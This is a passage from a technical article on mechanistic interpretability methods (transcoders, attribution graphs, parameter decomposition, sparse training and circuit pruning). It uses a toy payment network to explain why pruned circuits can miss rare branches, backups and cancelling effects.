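A missing feature can go unnoticed. Without a donation feature, the dictionary would represent a donation as payroll plus refund. The reconstruction would be exact, and a reader would see two familiar concepts and no sign that the network was treating the payment as something else.

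### From features to an attribution graph

A dictionary supplies the graph's nodes, but to get the edges, researchers need to know how features at one layer affect features at the next. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The MLPs are hard to trace because each neuron combines many features and then applies a nonlinear step.

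A transcoder replaces the MLP with a step that is easier to trace. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an autoencoder learns to reproduce a model's values at one point, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder makes this prediction using a few active features.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graph, because one feature can replace similar features at each of several layers. Training minimizes the squared error in the MLP outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model.

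Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. Still, the features on their own often give a different answer from the model they are supposed to explain.

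To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement. They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation (a rescaling step) at their values from the original model's run. They also add an error term at each layer, equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the MLP outputs 5.0 and the features add up to 4.2, the error term is 0.8. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that this corrected version can match the original's internal values exactly.

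The error term makes up whatever the transcoder misses, however bad the transcoder is, so the exact match is not evidence that the features are right. The match also holds for only one prompt, because the correction of 0.8 would be wrong for a different input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the error terms as specific to the input.

The attribution graph shows how the corrected model reaches its answer. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the value

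*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the activity of the source and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the strength of the connection between them. Freezing attention and normalisation makes these effects add up, so the total input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

*Circuit Tracing* includes a graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information moved between words but can't explain why the model moved it.

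Error nodes cause a different kind of gap because they have no incoming edges, so anyone tracing a path back from the output has to stop there. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures this gap in two ways. The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than errors, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along paths without error nodes. The best of the four transcoder designs in the comparison scored 0.90 for completeness but 0.62 for replacement. Small gaps compound along a path, so features that account for 90% of the influence at each of five steps account for only 59% of it overall.

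Even a path without error nodes may be wrong, since the transcoder can reach the same values as the original model by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. They also tried to read the connections between features without reference to a prompt, which would be closer to describing the whole network. Those connections were often harder to interpret because features that rarely act together can still have large weights between them. The approach did help them explain how the model adds small numbers.

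### Splitting the weights into parts

A transcoder has a different design from the network it imitates, so it can compute things in ways that the network can't. Parameter decomposition avoids this by writing the network's own weights as a sum of parts. Braun and colleagues wanted the parts to meet three goals:

- **Faithfulness:** the parts add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible to produce its output on any one input.
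- **Simplicity:** each part involves as little computation as possible, which in practice means that it spans few layers and few independent directions.

One example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but they can still form one part. Removing that part should change the output when the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged otherwise.

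Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts using three training terms. The first penalises any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output on each input, then adds up only the top *k* parts and trains them to reproduce that output. The third penalises complicated parts. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons, with small errors.

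The method would have been difficult to use on much larger networks. Each part is as big as the whole network, so a hundred parts for a network with a billion weights would take a hundred billion numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that users have to choose *k* in advance and that gradients are often a poor guide to what a part does.

They replaced the large parts with subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, reads a single direction and writes to a single direction. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Subcomponents that work together can later form a larger part.

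They also replaced gradients with random ablations. An auxiliary network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A subcomponent therefore stays intact when *g* is 1 and can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1 when *g* is 0. Since training also penalises high values of *g*, the importance should be high only when the network needs the subcomponent.

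In the payment network, for example, multiplying the weights from *p* and *q* by any number between 0 and 1 doesn't affect an ordinary payment, because *h₂* stays at zero, so their importance for that payment can be 0. If the payment has both marks, halving the weights sets *h₂* to zero and the network blocks a payment it would have allowed, so their importance has to be high.

### Choosing the worst ablations

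Random sampling covers only a small fraction of the possible combinations, which matters when two parts cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to a score and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a description could omit both even though removing only one would change the result.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added a search for the worst case in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, finds partial removals of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that most increase the KL divergence from the original output, and trains the decomposition to keep that divergence low. This also makes it harder for a decomposition to score well by using a separate part for every training example. Each part could reproduce the original output on its own example perfectly when all the others are off, but switching some of them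 on would ruin the result.

One decomposition covered a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except for the matrices that convert tokens to and from internal values. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

They tested the decomposition by running the model on different selections of subcomponents. The last column below gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

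| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model loses little accuracy when it uses all the subcomponents, but a reader would want to look only at the important ones. With those alone, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through its training. The increase in loss matters even though it looks small, because the last small improvements in a language model take most of the training.

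The decomposition also failed under strong attack. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like it to be more robust, but they argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since an adversary can combine tiny effects from many parts that hardly matter. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people are likely to make in practice.

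That is sensible for someone who wants to edit the model or predict its usual behaviour. But even complete robustness to ablations would not be enough for finding rare branches. The adversary chooses which parts to remove, while the inputs still come from the data, so the test can't show what a part does on inputs missing from the data.

Parameter decomposition does have advantages over transcoders. It handles attention layers as well as MLPs, and it found subcomponents that work across several attention heads. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in separate runs with limits from half to four times the original. The number of live transcoder features rose almost in line with dictionary size, as general features split into narrower ones. In the main comparison, parameter decomposition also lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts, but this advantage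 disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on matched objectives.

Attribution graphs can use subcomponents as nodes. In one example, the model gave a 55% probability to the correct token for closing an angled bracket. Removing two subcomponents singled out in the graph lowered this to 5%. However, Bushnaq and colleagues caution that a graph of influences doesn't specify the calculation. Unlike pseudocode, the graph alone isn't enough to work out the model's answer.

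### Training with most weights set to zero

Gao and colleagues avoided much of the untangling by making the neurons easier to use as nodes. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four values to be active at once.

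They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, then counted its edges. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

Sparser models were less capable, but enlarging a model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. A larger model has more possible places for its connections and needs fewer of them per neuron. Larger and sparser models therefore had smaller circuits at the same level of capability.

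The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so this explanation omits most of their connections.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, and a high average indicates nesting. Before testing, Gao and colleagues inferred from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full model did fail on longer lists. A transparency function should make this sort of prediction possible.

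They tested the circuits with two kinds of ablation. Performance on the task was preserved when they replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value, but fell severely when they removed only the circuit. Other researchers have since disputed how much these circuits reveal about the model.

The main drawback is inefficiency. The training procedure computes an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero, so the sparsest models need about a thousand updates for each weight they keep. Gao and colleagues call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them to reach the capability of leading models. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they examined closely took a researcher about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*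 (2025) says that large parts of the models remain unexplained.

OpenAI proposes either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing models. To pursue the second option, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small "bridge" networks that translate values between them at every layer. They trained the pair so that a computation could switch from one model to the other partway through and still give nearly the same output. The results are preliminary.

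### What is missing before any pruning

Attribution graphs for ordinary payments, even 10,000 of them, would not include the payment network's hidden branch, because only active features become nodes. If someone happened to try a payment with both marks, the branch might appear as a feature, as a misleading combination of common features, or as a large error node, which would at least show that something was missing. A graph may also omit some active features for practical reasons. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces connections for only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

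Parameter decomposition keeps all the weights, if you count the remainder that the subcomponents fail to capture. But if the two marks never occur together in the data, training provides no signal that the branch is important. Its weights could end up in the remainder or in a subcomponent that looks dead. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its average importance is above one in a million, so one that was essential on only one token in two million would not count as alive.

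In a weight-sparse model, the branch would be three nonzero weights that anyone could inspect, and the full graph would leave nothing out. For a network that a bank already uses, though, bridges to a sparse model would help only if the sparse model had copied the branch. Training would do little to make it copy a branch that the original used on one payment in a million.

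## How pruning shortens the graph and drops rare branches

Even a graph with well-chosen parts is usually too large to read. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges when researchers draw it with attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and an attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions. Researchers therefore prune these graphs by removing edges one at a time, training switches that turn edges off, or ranking components by influence and keeping the highest-ranked. Each method discards whatever makes little difference on the prompts used, which usually includes any branch those prompts don't trigger.

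### Removing edges one at a time

Researchers used to find circuits by disabling parts of a network by hand and watching the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their program, ACDC, needs a set of prompts for one task, a corrupted partner for each prompt, and a threshold τ. It works backwards from the output:

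1. Take an edge that leads into the current node and replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure the average KL divergence between the full network and the graph without that edge.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. After testing every edge into the node, move on to the next node, and stop when no nodes are left.

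In one test, GPT-2 had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. ACDC compares each new graph with the already pruned one, so small increases can add up. With τ = 0.001 and 30,000 removals, the rule guarantees only that the final divergence is below 30 nats, which is too loose a bound to be useful in practice. ACDC also tests each edge only once, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that raising τ gives a smaller circuit that may match the network less closely.

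Testing every edge separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every removal at once. It then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. The estimates can be poor, partly because they ignore how the effect of one removal depends on the others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that in models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from a refined version of EAP recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%.

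### Training masks on the edges

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose all the edges together. They give each edge a mask *z* between 0 and 1, and the edge then carries

*z* × (value on the normal prompt) + (1 − *z*) × (value on the corrupted prompt).

If those values are 4 and 1, a mask of 0.5 passes on 2.5. Training adjusts only the masks and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The goal is to keep the average KL divergence low while moving the share of removed edges towards a target.

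For GPT-2, training lasts 3,000 steps, and the target rises gradually over the first 2,500. Training stops after the set number of steps, even if the circuit is still inaccurate. The program then rounds every mask to 0 or 1 and returns the edges whose masks are 1. Most of the GPT-2 tasks used 150 or 200 training prompts, each with a corrupted partner.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a varied version of the IOI task, with each method removing about 96.6% of the edges:

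| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. On a task about true and false expressions, it reduced CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, to a circuit of 1,041 edges. The circuit got 79% of answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. Each run took 32 GPUs about 35 hours. Bhaskar and colleagues say that a circuit with over 1,000 edges is still difficult to interpret.

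### Masks on neurons and weights

An edge between two attention heads or MLPs may carry the output of thousands of neurons. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put masks on nodes rather than edges, from whole blocks down to single neurons. They train the masks on 150 or 200 prompts with corrupted partners, minimising KL divergence plus a penalty on the number of active masks. After a fixed number of passes through the data, the program rounds the masks. Removing a block also removes everything inside it.

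On IOI, this left only 21 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, compared with 41 for Edge Pruning. But it also left about two-thirds of the hidden neurons in the MLPs, so counting only heads makes the circuit look much shorter than it is. The result also doesn't show which of the remaining nodes exchange information, which a reader would need to know to follow the computation.

DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, puts masks on individual weights as well as edges. It replaces whatever it removes with zero, so it needs task prompts but no corrupted partners. Training pursues three goals:

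- The circuit should give the same answers as the full network.
- The network without the circuit should do no better than chance.
- The circuit should keep as few weights and edges as possible.

In the published version, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), the circuits preserved 93 to 100% of the model's performance with 1 to 7% of its weights and connections. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* observes that methods that choose edges jointly tend to beat greedy ones. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applied DiscoGP to models that process sound.

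Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because a value from another prompt can still carry information about the original prompt. They found that earlier circuits performed near chance once zeros replaced everything else. This means those circuits couldn't do the task without the rest of the network, but it doesn't prove they were wrong, because zeros can also cause spoofing.

### Cutting an attribution graph by influence

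An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so pruning it requires no further data. Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of absolute values for all edges into the same node, which gives the edge's share of that node's input. If a feature supplies 50% of the input to another feature, which supplies 20% of the input to the output, the first has an influence of 10% along that path. Its total influence is the sum of its influence along all paths to the output.

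The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then keeps the most influential remaining edges until they account for 98%. It doesn't rerun the model to check whether the smaller graph gives the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable. Pruning typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

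On one prompt, an 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a 95% threshold left 236 nodes and raised the score to 0.87. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, still use the same 80% and 98% cuts. *DifFRACT* exempts error nodes from pruning, which at least keeps the known gaps visible. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a 95% threshold, which typically reduces the number of features from 600–5,000 to 200–700.

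A branch's rarity doesn't affect pruning if the researcher traces a prompt that triggers it. In the payment network, a payment of $8,000 with both marks gets +3 from *h₁* and −100 from *h₂*. *h₂* therefore has about 97% of the direct influence on the score, and if we rank only these two, an 80% cut keeps *h₂* and drops *h₁*. If the researcher instead traces a payment without the marks, *h₂* is inactive and never enters the graph.

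### When a branch costs more than it contributes

ACDC and the mask methods average over many prompts, so for them rarity matters a great deal. Suppose a branch has *k* edges and affects a share *p* of inputs. Removing it costs *d* nats on each of those inputs and nothing on the others, so the average divergence rises by *p* × *d*. The objective with λ charges λ for every edge, so removing the branch saves λ × *k*. The best score therefore comes from dropping the branch whenever

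*p* × *d* < λ × *k*.

Suppose a branch has 10 edges and affects one input in 100,000, and removing it raises the divergence on that input by 8 nats. This is a severe error: the circuit would give about a 1 in 3,000 chance to a token that the network was certain of. With λ = 0.001 per edge, keeping the branch lowers the average divergence by 0.00008 nats but adds 0.01 to the length penalty, which is 125 times as much, so pruning removes it. If the circuit's average divergence was 0.20 nats before, it is now 0.20008, a change too small to notice in the reported score.

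Pruning would keep the branch if it affected at least one input in 800. A larger error on the rare inputs would hardly ever be enough, because it would have to reach 1,000 nats. Reducing λ to 0.000008 would keep the branch, but it would also keep every other edge that contributes at least that much, and the graph might become too long to read. A better option is to multiply the error on these inputs by a severity weight. A weight of 125 or more would keep the branch without lowering the penalty on every edge.

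ACDC is somewhat more lenient because it tests one edge at a time. If the branch needs all ten edges to work, removing any one of them raises the average error by the full 0.00008 nats, and ACDC compares this increase with τ alone, not with the penalty for ten edges. With τ = 0.001, a branch whose removal adds 8 nats of error on the inputs it affects survives if it affects at least one input in 8,000. The branch in the example still fails this test. Once ACDC has removed one edge, the other nine do nothing, so it can remove them without adding error.

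Edge Pruning applies the same pressure during training. It trains for 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each, or 96,000 prompts in total, so a branch that acts on one prompt in 100,000 would affect about one step. That step would push the branch's masks up, while the size target would push them down on almost all the other steps.

A similar bias applies to the output because KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so a circuit can score well by getting the likely tokens right. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the most likely part of a model's output. A very short graph may therefore omit components that affect only unlikely tokens, even if those components are active on every prompt.

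### When the prompts never trigger the branch

These calculations assume that the search uses the true frequency *p*, but it uses the frequency in its data. A set of 10,000 random prompts has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one prompt that triggers the branch. For a 95% chance, researchers would need about 300,000 prompts. With 200, as in many of the GPT-2 experiments, the chance is 0.2%.

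One example may not be enough to save the branch either. If one of the 10,000 prompts triggers it, removing it raises the average by 8 / 10,000, or 0.0008 nats. That is less than the 0.01 penalty for its edges, so the search would drop the branch even though the data includes an example of it. A severity weight of 12.5 on that prompt would now be enough, but someone would first have to notice that the prompt deserved one.

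More prompts of the same kind may not help, because researchers usually build prompts for circuit searches from templates to make the task clear. Bhaskar and colleagues' year-comparison prompts, for example, come from five templates with 120 choices of noun. If the trigger is a word that appears in neither the templates nor the nouns, it will never appear in the data, however many prompts they generate.

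The search can also miss a branch whose trigger is present. When ACDC or Edge Pruning removes an edge, it substitutes the value from the corrupted prompt. If both prompts contain the trigger, the branch may have the same value on both, in which case removing its edges changes nothing. For example, swapping the names in an IOI sentence would not reveal a branch that depends on an unusual word elsewhere in it. To test for that branch, researchers would need a pair in which only one prompt contains the word.

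### Backup components

A search can also drop a component that is active on many of its prompts if another component does the same job. Suppose a larger payment network has one feature for a sanctioned recipient's name and another for the recipient's account number, and either one is enough to block the payment. Both are active on nearly every payment to a sanctioned recipient. If ACDC tests the account feature first, removing it changes nothing on those payments, so ACDC drops it and keeps the name feature, which is now essential. If ACDC had tested the name feature first, it would have kept the account feature instead.

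EAP can lose both. It scores each edge while the other is intact, so neither seems to matter.

If someone misspells the recipient's name, the full network still blocks the payment because it recognises the account number, but the circuit omits the account-number feature and lets the payment through. The description would also mislead an engineer who wanted to turn off this kind of blocking, since removing the one feature in the circuit would leave the omitted one working.

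Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such a pair as an OR gate, because either input is enough. In an AND gate, every input is necessary, and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. They show that the smallest circuit that best matches the network's output needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. A better search for small, faithful circuits therefore won't restore the backup, because the smallest faithful circuit omits it.

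They remedy this by running the search in both directions. ACDC and Edge Pruning usually start with the normal prompt and insert corrupted values. Researchers can instead start with the corrupted prompt and restore the normal values, keeping those that bring back the original output. In the sanctions example, restoring either feature brings back the block, so both count as important.

The reverse search has the opposite weakness and could miss the hidden branch in the payment network. That branch is an AND gate that needs both the word and the three digits, so if the corrupted payment has neither, restoring just one has no effect.

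Chen and colleagues combine the results of the normal and reverse searches to recover all three types of gate. An edge that only the normal search finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only the reverse search finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The two searches need comparable thresholds, or the method will misclassify some edges. The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, which considerably simplifies a deep network.

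Other evidence suggests that interchangeable parts are common. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points and found circuits of very similar size and accuracy, but two of these circuits typically shared only about 50 to 70% of their edges. Removing some edges affected a circuit but not the full network, possibly because the network had a backup that the circuit lacked. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend checking any finding from a circuit on the full model.

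DiscoGP's second training goal penalises leaving a working backup outside the circuit, because the rest of the network could then still do the task. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines attribution scores with pruning, and in a case study on IOI it recovered a group of attention heads that other methods often miss. These methods should give more complete accounts of common behaviour, but they can only find backups for behaviour that occurs in their prompts.

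### Effects that cancel

Two components that each have a large effect can appear irrelevant together if their effects usually cancel. Suppose a version of the payment network has one component that adds 4 to every score and another that subtracts 4 on every day except 29 February. On ordinary days, a circuit that omits both gives exactly the same scores as the network. On 29 February the subtraction stops, so the network blocks every payment, while the circuit still allows small ones.

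Edge Pruning could fade out both components together, because the errors cancel at every stage. ACDC would probably keep them, since removing either one alone changes many verdicts. But ACDC accepts any removal that raises the divergence by less than τ, including one that lowers it, so a later removal can also cancel the error from an earlier one. The final score may then look good even though both removed components matter on other inputs.

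The evidence for this in real models is indirect. In the IOI task, GPT-2 has some "negative" attention heads that work against the correct answer. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed these heads when it used logit difference as its measure, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. They attribute this to optimising a single measure, since removing a component that worsens the score improves it. A description without these heads would understate how much of the model works against the correct answer.

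Haider and colleagues found that pruning slightly improved the score on the year-comparison task, from 0.371 for the full model to 0.391 for the circuit. They suggest that pruning removed interference from redundant heads. That's plausible, but those heads are still part of the full model and may be useful on prompts outside the task.

The influence cut is less vulnerable to cancellation because it ignores signs, so +4 and −4 both count as 4. However, each edge in an attribution graph already combines several routes through the attention heads, and if two of those routes cancel, the edge will be small before the program removes its sign.

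### What the weights can add

A severity weight can help keep a rare branch only if some prompt in the data triggers it. If none does, removing the branch causes zero error on every prompt, so multiplying the errors by 125 or using the largest error instead of the average still gives zero. Someone has to supply a triggering prompt, and a person who could write one would probably know about the branch already.

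The weights contain the branch whether or not any prompt triggers it. In the payment network, a reader can see a connection of −100 from *h₂* to the score. But the size of one weight can mislead, since rescaling *h₂* can change the weight without changing any score. A safer measure is the largest effect each component could have. Since *p* and *q* are at most 1, *h₂* can lower the score by up to 100 points, while *h₁* can raise it by at most 95 for a payment within the bank's limit. By this measure, *h₂* is the most important component in the network, although an average over ordinary payments would rank it last.

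This is much harder in a language model. When Ameisen and colleagues read the connections between transcoder features without choosing a prompt, the results were cluttered with large weights between features that rarely act together. Keeping only connections between features that are often active on the same text would reduce this clutter, but it would also discard the rare combinations that a safety check is meant to find. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it would also miss cases where one feature consistently stops another from activating, since the two would never be active together.

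Their basic method also leaves out connections that pass through attention, and a rare trigger may have no feature of its own. Reading the weights this way could still give researchers a list of suspicious connections. They could write a prompt meant to activate each one. Running these prompts through the original model would supply the triggering examples that the pruning data lacked.

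## What tests of pruned circuits have found

A pruned circuit can misdescribe a network in two ways. It can be incomplete, lacking a component that the network relies on, or invented, reaching its answers by a route that the network doesn't use. The payment circuit that runs from *a* through *h₁* to the score is incomplete. The network does use that route, and adding the branch through *h₂* would make the circuit right for every payment.

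In an invented example, all large payments in the test data have long memos and all small ones have short memos. One component of the network adds 10 to the score for a long memo, and another subtracts 10. They cancel in the full network, so memo length makes no difference. If pruning keeps only the component that adds 10, the resulting circuit blocks exactly the right payments in the data. But "blocks payments with long memos" is false of the full network, and adding *h₂* wouldn't make it true.

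Testing a circuit on new inputs can expose either fault. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the circuit's components do the same thing in the full network as in the circuit.

### The worst cases for three published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for errors that an average hides. They searched for the inputs on which the outputs of three published circuits differed most from those of the full models. Two circuits were for GPT-2, one for the IOI task and one for the year-comparison task. The third was from a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. This model is given a function's parameters and descriptions of some of them, and has to name the next parameter.

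For each task, they paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, for a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the normal prompt, with activations resampled from the corrupted one, and measured the KL divergence between its output and the full model's. In a second test, they matched the prompts as the circuits' original developers had. In IOI, for example, both prompts in a matched pair mention the same place and object.

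| Circuit | Mean KL, any pairs | Maximum | Mean KL, matched pairs | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Year comparison | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

They defend the harsher test by arguing that the published account of the IOI circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. That is a fair challenge to the account, but some of the extra divergence probably comes from spoofing by the mismatched values. The circuits do better on the matched test, but the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one bad matched case, Jacob gives a necklace to someone after he and Stephen have had fun at a house. The full model answers "Stephen", while the circuit confidently answers "Jacob".

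The IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active around romantic objects. If so, this would be a real example of pruning dropping a branch, though the branch would not be very rare, because the prompts used only eight objects.

The ten worst pairs support this idea only weakly, because four of them use the same sentence about a kiss and another four, including the worst, involve a basketball. Grouping all the pairs by object gives better support, since romantic objects also have high errors there, as do some others. Nobody has yet identified the components responsible.

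The size of the divergences also calls for some caution. In two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely answer is the same name that the full model gives. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit must give that name a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, which should limit the divergence to about 11 nats. The reported figures for those two pairs are above 13, possibly because the calculation covered more than the final token. The wrong answers are therefore firmer evidence than the exact numbers.

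The documentation circuit's failures look more like spoofing. Seven of its ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, for a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit output "file", which wasn't a parameter in the normal prompt. Components outside the circuit can therefore override it, but this doesn't show what they contribute when nobody has tampered with them.

The year-comparison circuit held up much better. Its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst pairs. The reason these pairs were the worst was also predictable. A war that began in 1694 can end only in '95 to '99, whereas the corrupted prompt's '01 allows almost any end year, so the two sets of probabilities differ as much as they can.

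### How many prompts a worst-case test needs

A sample can't give an upper bound on the largest error, but it can give one on a percentile. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many prompts this takes. Let *p* be the percentile of interest, written as a fraction, and let ε be a safety margin. Run *n* independent prompts, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the error at position

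*k* = (*p* + ε) × *n*, rounded up.

This error is below the true percentile only if at least *k* of the *n* errors are. Each error falls below the true percentile with probability *p*, so the number that do, *Y*, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The chance that the estimate is high enough is therefore

P(*Y* ≤ *k* − 1), where *Y* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*).

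For the 99th percentile, a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence require 1,049 prompts. Position *k* is then 1,044, so the upper bound is the sixth-largest error in the sample.

The million pairs above reuse the same 1,000 prompts on each side, so they don't count as a million independent samples. Treating them as 1,000 samples gives about 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin.

A bound on the 99th percentile of error places no limit on the error for the worst 1% of inputs, so it could miss a branch that acts on one input in a million. The prompts also have to come from the distribution that the network will be used on, because prompts built from eight objects cannot test a ninth, however many prompts there are.

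### One circuit for several mechanisms

A circuit can also fail because the researchers treated different computations as one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and identifying which object was in a given box. They took the highest-scoring 5% of edges in Llama 3.1 8B as the circuit, then measured the share of the logit difference it recovered on each task.

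| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, although neither of the separate circuits can do the other's task. It is mostly a combination of the two, as 98% of its edges were in at least one of them. A reader who saw only its score could mistake it for a single algorithm.

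Researchers rarely mix tasks on purpose, but a model may also use several mechanisms for a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the subject matter or the number of items while keeping the rule the same. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing only if its shortfall exceeded the measurement noise.

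Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. On the box task, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But in a task about continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

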